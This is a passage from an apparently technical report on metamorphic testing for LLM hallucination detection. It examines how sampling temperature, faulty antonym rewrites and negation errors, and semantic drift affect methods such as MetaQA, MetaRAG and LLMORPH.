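Sampling the first answer at a higher temperature can add hallucinations. In the example, the model gives a wrong author about a third of the time at a temperature of 1, but almost never at 0.1. Temperature can also change a detector's F1 score even if the detector works exactly as before, because F1 depends on how common hallucinations are.

When the model generates rewrites, a higher temperature makes the wording more varied but also raises the risk that a rewrite changes the meaning. The method doesn't need this extra variety, because MetaQA and MetaRAG ask for several rewrites in one prompt. The model conditions each rewrite on the earlier ones, so even greedy decoding would normally produce different sentences.

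### Random verdicts can help or hurt

The effect on the verdicts is harder to predict. Suppose a verifier replies only Yes or No, and says Yes to a certain rewrite with probability *p* at a temperature of 1. At temperature *T* the probability becomes

$$p_T = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

A 60% chance of answering Yes at temperature 1 rises to 64% at 0.7 and to 98% at 0.1, so a model that only slightly prefers Yes will give that answer almost every time at the lowest setting.

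The next table shows how often an answer would be flagged at a threshold of 0.5, assuming five synonym rewrites, five antonym rewrites and independent verdicts. A verdict upholds the answer if it is Yes to a synonym rewrite or No to an antonym rewrite.

| Answer | How often verdicts uphold it at *T* = 1 | Flagged at *T* = 0.1 | Flagged at *T* = 0.7 | Flagged at *T* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 80% for every rewrite | almost 0% | 0.4% | 3% |
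| False | 60% for every rewrite | almost 0% | 27% | 37% |
| False | 60% for four rewrites, 40% for six | over 99% | 70% | 67% |

A low temperature removes the few false alarms on the true answer. It also helps detect the last false answer, because the verifier's preference depends on the wording and a low temperature removes the noise that obscures this dependence.

The other false answer becomes harder to detect at lower temperatures. The verifier's verdicts support it slightly more often than not under every wording, so their random variation is the only sign of uncertainty. At a temperature of 0.1, that variation disappears and the answer looks as certain as a well-known fact. Lower temperatures therefore help when rewording exposes the inconsistency, but they can hide a false answer that the model supports weakly but consistently across wordings.

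### Why repeated sampling needs randomness

Methods that ask the same question again, such as SelfCheckGPT, rely on sampling for all the variation in their answers. If the model in the example answers 20 times at a temperature of 1, it will name Eliot about 13 times, Brontë 5 times and Austen twice. At 0.1, there is a 99.9% chance that all 20 answers name Eliot.

SelfCheckGPT's expected score for "Eliot" would be 0.33 at a temperature of 1, 0.23 at 0.7 and almost 0 at 0.1, even though the model's underlying scores don't change. A SelfCheckGPT score near 0 at a low temperature is therefore weak evidence of how certain the model was.

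Rewriting can work without sampling randomness because each query contains a different sentence. At temperature 0, a verifier may still accept "Brontë penned *Middlemarch*" and reject "*Middlemarch* is the work of Brontë".

### MetaQA at four temperatures

Yang and colleagues ran MetaQA on GPT-3.5 at temperatures of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, using a random tenth of their questions, or about 158. Performance fell as the temperature rose, and they conclude that MetaQA is more accurate and more stable at lower temperatures. They had expected this because the method relies on accurate rewrites and verdicts. They report the size of the effect only in a chart.

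The experiment doesn't show which stage caused the decline, because the paper doesn't report varying the temperature of the answers, rewrites and verdicts separately. At higher temperatures, GPT-3.5 may have given different first answers, written worse rewrites or judged them less reliably. A tester could separate these effects by reusing one set of answers and rewrites while changing only the temperature of the verdicts, then changing the temperature of each other stage on its own.

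The sample is also small. MetaQA's average recall on GPT-3.5 was 0.69. If about half of the 158 answers were hallucinations, that figure would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The comparison between temperatures is somewhat more precise than that because it uses the same questions at each one. The highest temperature tested was 0.7, so the results don't cover a temperature of 1, which is now the only setting on some models.

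### MetaRAG with two rewriting temperatures

The MetaRAG experiments come closer to isolating the effect of the rewriting temperature. Sok and colleagues kept the verifier at a temperature of 0 in all 26 configurations and set the rewriting temperature to either 0 or 0.7. Nine pairs of configurations differ only in that setting, and all nine use GPT-4.1 mini to split the answers into factoids.

| Model that rewrites | Verifier | Rewrites of each kind | F1 at 0 | F1 at 0.7 | Difference |
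|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 | 2 | 0.861 | 0.874 | +0.013 |
| GPT-4.1 | Mixed | 2 | 0.939 | 0.878 | −0.061 |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | 2 | 0.853 | 0.866 | +0.013 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 | 2 | 0.824 | 0.841 | +0.017 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Mixed | 2 | 0.878 | 0.878 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 2 | 0.883 | 0.911 | +0.028 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 | 5 | 0.935 | 0.937 | +0.002 |
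| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 5 | 0.888 | 0.852 | −0.036 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Mixed | 5 | 0.915 | 0.866 | −0.049 |

F1 was higher at temperature 0.7 in five of the nine pairs, lower in three and equal in one. On average it was 0.008 lower at 0.7, a difference too small to matter on 67 answers.

Based on the precision and recall figures, these differences come from only a few answers. In the first pair, the whole gain comes from one fewer false alarm (9 instead of 10). In each of the five pairs where a temperature of 0.7 did better, hits and false alarms together differ by one or two answers. Even the largest drop, 0.061, comes from two more misses and two more false alarms.

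F1 can vary by more than this between repeat runs. When Sok and colleagues ran nine of the configurations with five random seeds each, the standard deviation of F1 ranged from 0.009 to 0.043. In the sixth pair in the table, F1 is 0.028 higher at temperature 0.7, but the configuration that scored 0.911 averaged only 0.862 over its repeat runs. That is below the 0.883 its partner scored in a single run, so the difference could easily be luck.

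Only two pairs have repeated runs at both rewriting temperatures, and their averages also differ only slightly. The first pair averaged 0.876 at temperature 0 and 0.891 at 0.7, and the seventh averaged 0.935 and 0.936.

The data therefore rule out a very large effect for these models and documents, but not a difference of a few hundredths in either direction. All three pairs with a clear drop involve either the mixed verifier or five rewrites of each kind, but with so few pairs this may be a coincidence.

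The two experiments are compatible. If the rewriting temperature matters as little in MetaQA as it seems to in MetaRAG, the decline Yang and colleagues found came mostly from the first answers or the verdicts. However, GPT-3.5 is weaker than GPT-4.1 and may produce worse rewrites at high temperatures. MetaQA's verifier also works without a source document, which may make its verdicts less certain and so more sensitive to temperature.

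### Why temperature 0 is still not fully repeatable

Greedy decoding involves no random choice, so in theory it always gives the same output for the same input. Zheng and colleagues point out that outputs can still vary in practice because of software and hardware.

One such reason is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the total. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A model's scores come from huge numbers of additions, and their order can depend on how the hardware divides the work, which may vary with the other requests it is processing. If two words are almost tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one scores higher. All later words depend on that choice, so the rest of the text may also differ.

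Companies may also change the software that runs a model. According to a developer's blog post, *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), Anthropic has said that a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical outputs.

MetaRAG's repeat runs seem to show this variation. Six of the nine repeated configurations used a temperature of 0 for both the rewrites and the verdicts, yet their F1 scores had standard deviations between 0.012 and 0.035. Some of this could come from the step that splits answers into factoids, whose temperature Sok and colleagues don't specify.

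### Telling a random verdict from a stable one

If a verifier accepts one rewrite and rejects another with the same meaning, the difference may be due to the wording or to chance. A tester can find out which by sending each rewrite several times in separate queries.

Suppose the verifier accepts "Brontë penned *Middlemarch*" in all five runs and rejects "*Middlemarch* is the work of Brontë" in all five. The difference in wording very likely caused the different verdicts. If it accepts each sentence about half the time, the verdicts are mostly random. That suggests the model is uncertain about the answer, but a violation in the first run is then only weak evidence that the wording matters.

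Five identical verdicts don't prove that a verdict is stable. If the verifier says Yes with probability *p*, the chance that *r* repeats all agree is

$$p^r + (1-p)^r$$

| Chance of the more common verdict | Chance that five repeats agree |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6% |
| 60% | 9% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

A verdict that flips one time in ten will therefore look stable in more than half of such checks. A tester would need 29 identical verdicts in a row to be 95% confident that the less common verdict occurs less than 10% of the time.

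Kim and colleagues ran this kind of check on their judge model, which compares a RAG system's answers before and after a change to the documents. They kept the change, the retrieved text and the answers fixed, and repeated only the final verdict, five times per case. They report that the verdicts were unanimous in 94 of 100 cases and that the majority matched the original verdict in 97. In the other three, the original verdict was probably an unlucky sample.

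Their check covers only the last step. They acknowledge that repeating the earlier steps, such as writing a false claim to insert, could also change the result. A tester who wants to measure all the randomness in a method has to repeat the entire procedure, including the rewrites.

Collecting five verdicts on each of ten rewrites would raise the number of queries in one MetaQA check from 13 to 53. To use fewer queries, MetaQA could repeat the verdicts only for answers that score close to the threshold, where one or two reversed verdicts could change the outcome.

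### Models without a temperature setting

The preferred temperature for MetaQA, 0.1, isn't available on many current models. Kim and colleagues used the default temperature for the GPT-5 family because, they note, OpenAI's interface doesn't let users set it. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a developer who requested 0.1 got an error message stating that the model supports only the default value of 1.

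OpenAI warns in its developer reference page *Create chat completion* that support for settings such as temperature can differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models. GPT-5.4, for instance, accepts a temperature only with its reasoning switched off. EvoLink, a company that resells access to AI models, lists temperature as a rejected setting on GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic has also begun to restrict temperature settings. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out the temperature and warns that some values cause an error. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) say the same can happen on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, but indicate that the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts other temperatures. Testers can still adjust the temperature of open-weight models they run on their own computers.

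Results that rewriting methods obtained at a temperature of 0.1 may therefore not carry over to newer models. A tester could still generate the rewrites using a model with an adjustable temperature, as MetaRAG allows different models for different steps. But MetaQA uses a model's own verdicts to test it, so using another model as the verifier would change what the test measures.

A temperature of 1 harms repeated sampling less, because SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy already sample at that temperature. SelfCheckGPT also uses a main answer generated at a temperature of 0, but a tester could replace it with the most common answer among the samples.

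#### Using a majority vote instead

A tester who can't lower the temperature can ask for each verdict several times and take the majority. If the verifier gives one verdict 80% of the time, the majority of five answers will match that verdict 94% of the time. If it gives one verdict 60% of the time, the majority will match it 68% of the time. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would have almost the same effect, raising the 80% to 94% and the 60% to 69%.

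A majority vote, like a low temperature, can therefore hide weak support for a false answer. Averaging the penalties from all the repeats avoids this. If the verifier upholds a false answer 60% of the time under every wording, the average penalty stays near 0.4, however many times the tester repeats the verdicts. That is below MetaQA's threshold of 0.5, so the tester would need a lower threshold to flag the answer.

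Repeats are also useful with reasoning models, which can write out intermediate steps before they reply. Users can't turn reasoning off on Claude Fable 5.2, although the model determines when to reason and how much. The reasoning is sampled word by word, so one run may include a relevant fact that another leaves out. The final Yes or No can then differ between runs, even when the reasoning in each run makes its answer nearly certain. A single verdict doesn't reveal this variation, even with its word probabilities.

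## Why do antonym rewrites go wrong?

An antonym rewrite must be true exactly when the original answer is false. Many sentences that look like opposites don't meet this standard, so even a perfect verifier can produce the wrong penalty when checking them. A verifier can also make mistakes on rewrites that do meet it.

### A double negation in MetaQA

One of the antonym rewrites in Yang and colleagues' brain example is faulty. The model had falsely answered that humans typically use about 10% of their brains, and it wrote "90% of their brains are typically unused by humans" as an opposite. It changed both "10%" to "90%" and "use" to "unused", and the two reversals cancel out, so the sentence repeats the myth. Yang and colleagues label it a double negation, although it doesn't contain the word "not".

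The verifier correctly answered No to this sentence. But the antonym rewrites of a true answer should also get a No, so MetaQA assigned a penalty of 0, which lowered the score of a false answer.

| Kind of rewrite | Verdicts in the published example | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | No, No, No, No | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Antonym | Yes, No, Yes, Yes, Not sure | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0.5 |

These penalties add up to 7.5. Dividing by the nine verdicts shown gives 0.83, but Yang and colleagues report a score of 0.75. Their abridged table shows two synonym rewrites with four verdicts, and three antonym rewrites with five verdicts. If MetaQA made its usual five rewrites of each kind, one synonym verdict is missing. If that verdict were Yes, it would add no penalty, and the score would be 7.5/10, or 0.75.

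On that reading, a correct negation with a Yes verdict would have raised the score to 0.85, and MetaQA would have flagged the myth even at a threshold of 0.8.

Other rewrites in the example are also imprecise. "The common estimate suggests that humans make use of around 10% of their brains" is meant as a synonym rewrite, but it describes an estimate, so it could be true even though the original answer is false. "Humans typically use more than 10% of their brains" works as an opposite only because the real figure is higher. If people used 3% of their brains, both this sentence and the original answer would be false.

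### Opposites that can both be false

"The soup is hot" and "The soup is not hot" are contradictories, so exactly one of them is true. "The soup is cold" is a contrary of "The soup is hot". They can't both be true, but both are false if the soup is lukewarm.

Suppose a model answers that the soup is hot when it is lukewarm. The verifier correctly rejects the antonym rewrite "The soup is cold", so the penalty is 0 and the hallucination goes undetected. If the soup is hot, the rewrite is also false, and a penalty of 0 is correct. Contraries such as "hot" and "cold", which can both be false but not both true, can therefore make the method miss a hallucination but can't make it flag a true answer.

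Adding a negative prefix often produces a contrary. For example, someone who is not happy is not necessarily unhappy. Other prefixed words are safe to use in rewrites, such as "impossible", which means the same as "not possible".

Words such as "all" cause the same problem. "All the planets have moons" is false because Mercury and Venus have none. Its contradictory, "Not all the planets have moons", is true. But if the rewriting model instead produces "None of the planets have moons", which is also false, MetaQA fails to count a point against the answer.

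An answer with several claims is also easy to negate badly. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and won three Nobel Prizes" is false because she won two. A natural-sounding negation is "Marie Curie was not born in Warsaw and did not win three Nobel Prizes", but this is false too, because she was born in Warsaw. The contradictory only requires that at least one of the claims is wrong:

$$\neg(A \land B) = \neg A \lor \neg B$$

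MetaRAG largely avoids this problem because it splits answers into factoids. Yu and colleagues tested an adapted version of MetaQA on whole answers, and the problem may have contributed to its low recall.

### Negation that reaches the wrong part

The scope of a negation is the part of the sentence it applies to. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (Asher and Bhar, 2024) reports scope errors in a test set of sentences that people had negated by hand. The set labeled "a man was not smoking" as contradicting a description of a man smoking, but both can be true if there are two men. Asher and Bhar either corrected the label or rewrote the sentence so that it referred to the same man or to no man at all.

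The same thing happens with "Some planets have moons" and "Some planets do not have moons". Both are true, so the verifier correctly accepts the rewrite, and the true answer gets a penalty of 1. Logicians call such pairs subcontraries, which can both be true but can't both be false, so they cause false alarms but not misses.

An antonym rewrite can also negate a side detail instead of the main claim. If the answer is "The drug lowered blood pressure in adults", the rewrite "The drug lowered blood pressure in people who were not adults" is a claim about other patients. It may be true or false regardless of what the drug did in adults, so it can cause both kinds of error.

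The scope of a negation also matters for the verdicts. Asher and Bhar wrote rules for deciding whether one sentence follows from another when either contains a negation. On one test set, rules that applied every negation to the whole sentence were right in 85% of cases, while rules that accounted for scope were right in 94%.

#### Assumptions that survive negation

Negating a sentence can leave its presuppositions unchanged. "Einstein's 1920 Nobel Prize was for his work on light" presupposes that he won the 1920 prize, but he won the 1921 prize. The negation, "Einstein's 1920 Nobel Prize was not for his work on light", has the same false presupposition. A careful verifier may reject both sentences or answer "not sure", giving the antonym rewrite of this false answer a penalty of 0 or 0.5 instead of 1.

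A less careful verifier may miss the wrong year. It then accepts the synonym rewrites and rejects the antonym rewrites, so the false answer scores 0. *Whispers that Shake Foundations* (2024) tested an older model, Llama 2 13B, on this sort of mistake. The model answered all 4,004 direct questions correctly, but only 24.3% of the corresponding questions with a false premise.

Yang and colleagues believe their verification prompt handles questions based on myths, such as "How many days did it take to create the world?" Negating the answer doesn't remove the question's assumption, because "It did not take six days to create the world" still implies that someone created it.

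Putting "It is not true that" in front of the whole answer avoids most of these faults. It negates "all" and "and" correctly and makes it easier for the verifier to reject a false assumption. But it gives only one wording, while the method needs several.

### What each fault does to the score

The next table assumes a verifier that knows the facts and reads every rewrite correctly.

| Antonym rewrite | Penalty if the answer is true | Penalty if the answer is false | Possible error |
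|---|---|---|---|
| Correct negation | 0 | 1 | None |
| Double negation | 1 | 0 | False alarm or miss |
| Contrary, such as "none" for "not all" | 0 | 0 or 1 | Miss |
| Subcontrary, such as "some do not" | 0 or 1 | 1 | False alarm |
| Negation of a side detail | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | False alarm or miss |
| Negation that keeps a false presupposition | Cannot occur | 0 or 0.5 | Miss |

With ten rewrites, each reversed penalty moves the score by 0.1. In the earlier *Middlemarch* example, two double negations could raise the true answer's score from 0.05 to 0.25, still well below the threshold of 0.5. One reversed penalty could lower the false answer's score from 0.65 to 0.55, but two could lower it to 0.45, and MetaQA would then miss the false answer.

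The average effect of double negations has a simple form. As before, the verifier accepts synonym rewrites with probability *s* and correct antonym rewrites with probability *a*. A double negation has the same meaning as a synonym rewrite, so its probability is also *s*. If *k* of the *n* antonym rewrites are double negations, the expected score is

$$E[S] = 0.5 - \frac{s-a}{2}\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)$$

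With five antonym rewrites, each double negation therefore moves the expected score a fifth of the way from its original value to 0.5. The expected score reaches 0.5 only if all five rewrites are faulty. But individual scores vary around the expected score, so errors become more common as it gets closer to 0.5. The next table gives the share of answers flagged at a threshold of 0.5, assuming independent verdicts and no "Not sure" replies.

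| Double negations among ten rewrites | True answers, verdicts 80% accurate | False answers, verdicts 80% accurate | False answers, verdicts 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 99% | 83% |
| 1 | 7% | 98% | 80% |
| 2 | 15% | 96% | 76% |

Two double negations raise the false alarm rate from 3% to 15% but have less effect on the false answers, partly because MetaQA flags answers that score exactly 0.5. If the faulty rewrites were contraries that happened to be false, the false alarm rate would stay at 3%, and the results for false answers would be the same as with double negations.

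### When the verifier misreads a correct negation

A sound rewrite can also lead to a wrong penalty if the verifier ignores the word "not" or tends to reject negated sentences whatever they mean. The score alone doesn't show whether the rewrite or the verifier was at fault, so someone has to read the rewrite.

Ignoring "not" usually has the same effect as a double negation. The verifier accepts the negation of a statement it would accept, and rejects the negation of a statement it would reject. An exception occurs when the verifier also mistakes a false answer for a true one. It then accepts the antonym rewrites, which raises the hallucination score and helps to catch the false answer.

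A verifier that rejects nearly all negated sentences correctly gives a penalty of 0 to the antonym rewrites of true answers, but it also gives 0 to the antonym rewrites of false answers. This causes missed hallucinations, as contraries do.

#### Results from 2024 and 2025

Older models often failed to read or write negations correctly. Asher and Bhar asked Llama 2 7B whether one sentence followed from another when at least one of them was negated. It was right 71% of the time on one test set and 43% on another, which had three possible answers. On the second set, it was right only 12% of the time when only the first sentence was negated.

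Varshney, Raj and colleagues (2024) tested three open models of the same period in *Investigating and Addressing Hallucinations of LLMs in Tasks Involving Negation*. On prompts that negated a well-known fact, such as "Saturn is not the second largest planet in our solar system because", the models accepted the falsehood at least partly in about 64% of cases. When asked to write a fact from keywords that included "not", they produced false statements 72% of the time. Writing a true negated sentence is close to the rewriting model's task in MetaQA when the answer is false.

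Seo, Moon and Lim (2025) tested the verifier's task in *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*. They took statements from existing hallucination tests and had GPT-4o add one "not" to each, which made true statements false and vice versa. The models had to decide whether each statement was hallucinated. The MetaQA experiments also used two of these models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

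Negating the statements cut Llama 3's accuracy from 76.5% to 55.3% on question answering, and from 78.3% to 45.0% on dialogue, which is below chance. Both Llama 3 and Mistral tended to label negated statements as hallucinations. Across 1,200 negated statements on three tasks, half of them true, Mistral recognised 96% of the false ones but only 6.5% of the true ones. Llama 3 accepted 31% of the true ones and up to 30% of the false ones, so its labels barely distinguished true from false.

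A verifier like this Mistral model would seriously weaken MetaQA. If it accepts only 6.5% of true negations, a false answer has an expected score of only (1 + 0.065)/2, or 0.53, even when the verifier rejects all five synonym rewrites. If it accepts one of them, the expected score drops to 0.43. This may help explain why Mistral had the lowest recall in the MetaQA experiments. However, Seo and colleagues gave the models source material and worked examples, which MetaQA's verifier doesn't get, so its rates may differ.

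#### Results from 2026

Newer models still make mistakes with negation. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers to ordinary questions with their answers to the same questions with a negation added. A model fails if it still answers "Madrid" when asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" Llama 3.1 8B repeated its answer for 71% of the questions it had originally answered correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna for 52% and Claude Sonnet 5 for 40%. The best of the eight models, Gemma 3 27B, did so for 37%.

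Models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it. Yoon and colleagues traced this to a process inside the models they examined. After a negation, these models suppress the original answer and promote a default alternative of the same type, such as Paris. If the suppression is too weak, the model gives the original answer anyway. Extra training meant to strengthen this correction raised the rate at which Gemma 3 12B changed its answer from 58% to 97% on the questions it had trained for, and from 47% to 85% on the others.

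These figures probably overstate how often a current verifier misreads a negation. People rarely ask questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?", so a model might treat the "not" as a mistake. Judging a negated statement is a more natural task, and GPT-5.4-mini rarely failed on the negated questions in Gu and Chen's logic test.

Models may also process negation better internally than their answers suggest. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) found that open-weight models have components that handle negation correctly, but attention in the late layers favours simple shortcuts that lead to wrong answers. Disabling those late components greatly improved accuracy. Testers of a closed model can't do this because they don't have access to its internals.

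The form of the negation also matters. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* found very different accuracy when the same negation was written as a prefix rather than as the word "not". A verifier might therefore judge "It is unlikely" and "It is not likely" differently even when they mean the same thing. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) gave small models extra training on texts with different kinds of negation. Training on prefixes and suffixes raised the accuracy of BERT-large, an older model, on questions about negated passages from 46.8% to 50.1%. Training on single words such as "not", the focus of most earlier work, raised it only to 48.3%.

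### Do prompt rules prevent faulty negations?

MetaQA's antonym prompt includes a warning against double negations, but the brain example shows that they can still occur. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they sometimes encountered double negations and that these could cause false positives or false negatives, but they don't report how many they found.

One of the prompt's own examples is also not a strict negation. "Baseball is the most popular sport in Japan" is negated as "Japan does not consider baseball as the most popular sport". These could both be true, because the original is about what is popular and the negation is about what the country considers popular.

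MetaRAG's prompt is stricter. It bans double negations, new information and any wording that preserves the original meaning, and it includes labelled examples for the factoid "Einstein was born in Germany":

| Rewrite | Label in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Einstein was not born in Germany. | Good |
| Einstein visited Germany. | Bad: not a contradiction |
| Einstein was born in Austria. | Bad: adds new information |
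| Einstein was not not born in Germany. | Bad: double negation |

The Austrian example is a contrary, so the ban on new information also prevents some misses. The double negation is a less useful example, because "not not born" is far easier to spot than "90% unused". "Einstein was not born outside Germany" would be a better warning. Neither prompt has a rule about "all" and "none" or about false presuppositions.

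Nobody appears to have measured whether these rules work. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Sok and colleagues compared their prompt with the same prompt without the rules. A simple test would be to rewrite the same answers with both versions, then have people count the faulty negations without knowing which version produced them.

The closest evidence comes from Seo and colleagues, whose prompt also banned double negatives and required exactly one "not". GPT-4o negated 400 statements for two of their test sets, and only 288 passed automatic checks. The checks covered both the negation and its new true-or-false label, so not all of the 112 rejected were bad negations. The researchers read the 136 statements left in one of these sets and still found two double negations.

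Warnings have had mixed success in related tasks. Among the remedies Varshney and colleagues tried, a warning that the prompt might be misleading worked best when combined with worked examples, but the models still hallucinated often. In *This is not a Disimprovement* (2025), Barreto and Jana tested prompts that contained a warning or assigned the model a persona, and these improved overall accuracy on negation problems by at most 3.17 percentage points over the strongest alternatives. Both studies tested how models respond to negations in a prompt, so a warning could have a larger or smaller effect on how well models write negations.

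## How many reported inconsistencies are real errors?

In the largest study of metamorphic testing on language models, researchers read more than 900 reported violations and judged 62% to be real errors. The rest were false alarms, most often because the rewrite had accidentally changed the meaning (semantic drift). Repeating the test rarely exposes this fault because the rewrite is still faulty. Testers can screen rewrites before using them, but synonym and antonym rewrites need different checks.

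### How a rewrite drifts

Cho and colleagues describe two kinds of faulty rewrite. The first changes the input too much when the output should stay the same. In one of their tests, a deliberate misspelling turned the "capital" of Chile into the "apitpul" of Chile, which readers couldn't be expected to understand. Replacing a word with a synonym can also change too much. In *AEON*, Huang, He and colleagues (2022) give the example of a question about an iPhone that is "100% charged", which a testing tool changed to "100% indicted", even though the two words are synonyms only in the legal sense.

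The second kind changes the meaning too little when the output should change, as when a double negation restores the original meaning. An antonym rewrite can also describe a different event instead of contradicting the original answer. For example, "The bridge opened in 1932" becomes "The bridge closed in 1932". Both are true if the bridge opened in May that year and closed for repairs in November.

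Replacing a word with a synonym can preserve the correct answer in one task but change it in another. Cho and colleagues note that "tallest" and "highest" are interchangeable in a question about buildings. They aren't interchangeable for mountains, since Everest is the highest above sea level but Mauna Kea in Hawaii is taller from base to summit. Replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review keeps it positive, but may raise the score if the task is to rate how positive the review is.

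Drift causes a false alarm or a miss depending on whether the rewrite is a stronger or weaker claim than the original. The next table shows how a verifier with the correct facts judges two faulty synonym rewrites of "The bridge opened in 1932".

| Synonym rewrite | What drifted | If the answer is true | If the answer is false | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in May 1932. | Adds a detail | May be false, so a wrong penalty | False, so the right penalty | False alarm |
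| The bridge opened in the 1930s. | Loses a detail | True, so no penalty | May be true, so no penalty | Miss |

### Half a million tests

Cho and colleagues built a tool called LLMORPH that implements 36 of the 191 relations in their catalogue. They used 1,000 inputs for each of four tasks: answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, scoring sentiment, and naming the relation between two people or things. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, which newer models have since overtaken.

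Ordinary code made the simple changes, such as adding typos. Hermes 2 made the harder ones, such as paraphrases, although it was also one of the models under test. LLMORPH compared free-text outputs using a similarity score from a small language model. It counted two outputs as the same if they scored above 0.8 and as different if they scored below 0.4.

The 561,267 tests had an average failure rate of 18%. GPT-4 failed least often (14%) and Hermes 2 most often (21%).

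| Change to the input | Required output | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Same | 17% |
| Synonym substitution | Same | 19% |
| Antonym substitution | Different | 27% |
| Added negation | Different | 27% |

The higher rates for antonyms and negations don't show that these rewrites find more real errors. The rule that the output must differ is wrong for many inputs, and a correct new answer that resembles the old one can score above 0.4 and count as a failure. The 27% for antonyms is also uncertain. The same row of the results table splits the tests by whether the original output was correct, and the violations there add up to 36%, a difference the paper doesn't explain.

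#### Reading the violations

Cho and colleagues drew three violations at random from each combination of model, task and relation. Three of the researchers divided these among themselves and examined the inputs and outputs. On average, 62% were real errors. They report checking 937 violations in one place and 967 in another. Either is possible, since the design allows at most 972, and the margin of error is about 3 percentage points for both.

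*LLMORPH*, a short paper about the tool (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026), reports that false alarms made up between 0% and 70% of violations, depending on the relation and the task. The researchers sampled every combination of relation and task equally, so a relation that almost never failed counted as much toward the 62% average as one that failed in a quarter of its tests. The 62% is therefore not the share of real errors among all the violations that LLMORPH reported.

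Faulty rewrites were the most common cause of false alarms. Many others came from the way outputs were compared. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because the similarity score rated "unknown" and a longer reply with the same meaning as different. In the task about relations, 24% arose because more than one answer was right. For example, Charles II was both the "son" and the "successor" of Charles I. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, concludes that the similarity score effectively becomes part of the oracle.

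MetaQA largely avoids comparison errors because it has only three possible verdicts, but it is as exposed to faulty rewrites as LLMORPH.

Cho and colleagues consider their false alarm rate comparable to those in earlier work on language software. Of the 15 earlier results they list, only four reach 38% even in their worst configuration. But Huang and colleagues found that 44% of the tests from four older techniques were false alarms. Those techniques mostly swapped single words, without using a modern language model to check which synonym fits the sentence.

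Reading only the violations also misses some faulty rewrites. A rewrite that loses a detail tends to make a test pass when it should fail, so it usually won't appear among the violations. Counting such faults would require reading rewrites from tests that passed.

### A real error in the wrong place

If only the output for the rewrite was wrong, the error is real but is still a false alarm for someone looking for hallucinations in the original output. Cho and colleagues compared the original outputs with the datasets' answer keys, so we can check how often this happened. The table gives the share of original outputs that were wrong, calculated from their rounded results for all 36 relations.

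| Task | Wrong originals among all tests | Wrong originals among violations |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage | 24% | 25% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 29% | 32% |
| Sentiment | 18% | 19% |
| Relations between people or things | 87% | 88% |

Within each task, a violation barely changed the probability that the original output was wrong. This is probably because some wrong outputs stayed wrong in the same way after the rewrite and passed, while many correct outputs led to violations when the model made a mistake on the rewritten input.

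This is a reason not to treat a single violation as evidence of a hallucination, but it doesn't apply directly to MetaQA. Most of the 36 relations don't involve synonyms or antonyms, and each LLMORPH test usually has one follow-up input, whereas MetaQA averages ten verdicts. In MetaQA's own evaluation, the answers it flagged were false more often than answers in general. The answer keys are also unreliable for the last task in the table, where a correct relation that isn't in the key counts as wrong.

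### Why repeating a failed test doesn't help

Language models can give different outputs for the same input, so one precaution is to rerun each failed test and keep only the failures that recur. Cho and colleagues ran each of the 99,099 failed tests nine more times with the same inputs. Of these tests, 62% failed in at least six of the ten runs and 28% failed in all ten.

The failures that recurred weren't more likely to be real.

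| What the hand check found | Failed in all ten runs |
|---|---|
| Real error | 21% |
| False alarm of any kind | 23% |
| False alarm from a faulty rewrite | 46% |

Suppose a tester has 100 violations, 62 of them real, and keeps only those that fail ten times out of ten. About 13 real errors and 9 false alarms remain. The share of real errors falls slightly, from 62% to about 60%, and the tester has discarded 49 real errors.

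Repeating the test removes some false alarms. Those caused by the output comparison rarely appeared in every run, because the model's wording varied and the similarity score was eventually right. But a faulty rewrite stays the same from run to run. A model that correctly judges "The bridge closed in 1932" to be true will do so every time, and each run will count that answer as a violation.

Having the verifier judge the same rewrite repeatedly measures how random the verifier is, not whether the rewrite is a valid test. Generating a new rewrite is more useful because it may not contain the same fault. MetaQA partly does this by using ten rewrites, but one model writes them all and may make the same mistake in several.

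The tester can't tell from a changed verdict that a rewrite has drifted in meaning, because a real inconsistency also changes the verdict. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) compared a model's internal preferences between answers for a question and for a paraphrase with the same meaning. With the original wording, the later layers increasingly favoured the correct answer, while with the paraphrase they shifted towards an incorrect one. Discarding that paraphrase because it changed the answer would have hidden a real failure. The tester has to check for drift by comparing the two texts before the model under test gives any verdict.

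### Screening synonym rewrites

A general similarity score is a poor check for changes of meaning because, as Huang and colleagues point out, when a rewrite changes one word in a long sentence, the unchanged words keep the score high. Their method also compares short stretches of text around each change, so it compares "charged" and "indicted" in context. It detected changes of meaning with an average precision of 0.688, about 10% better than the best alternative.

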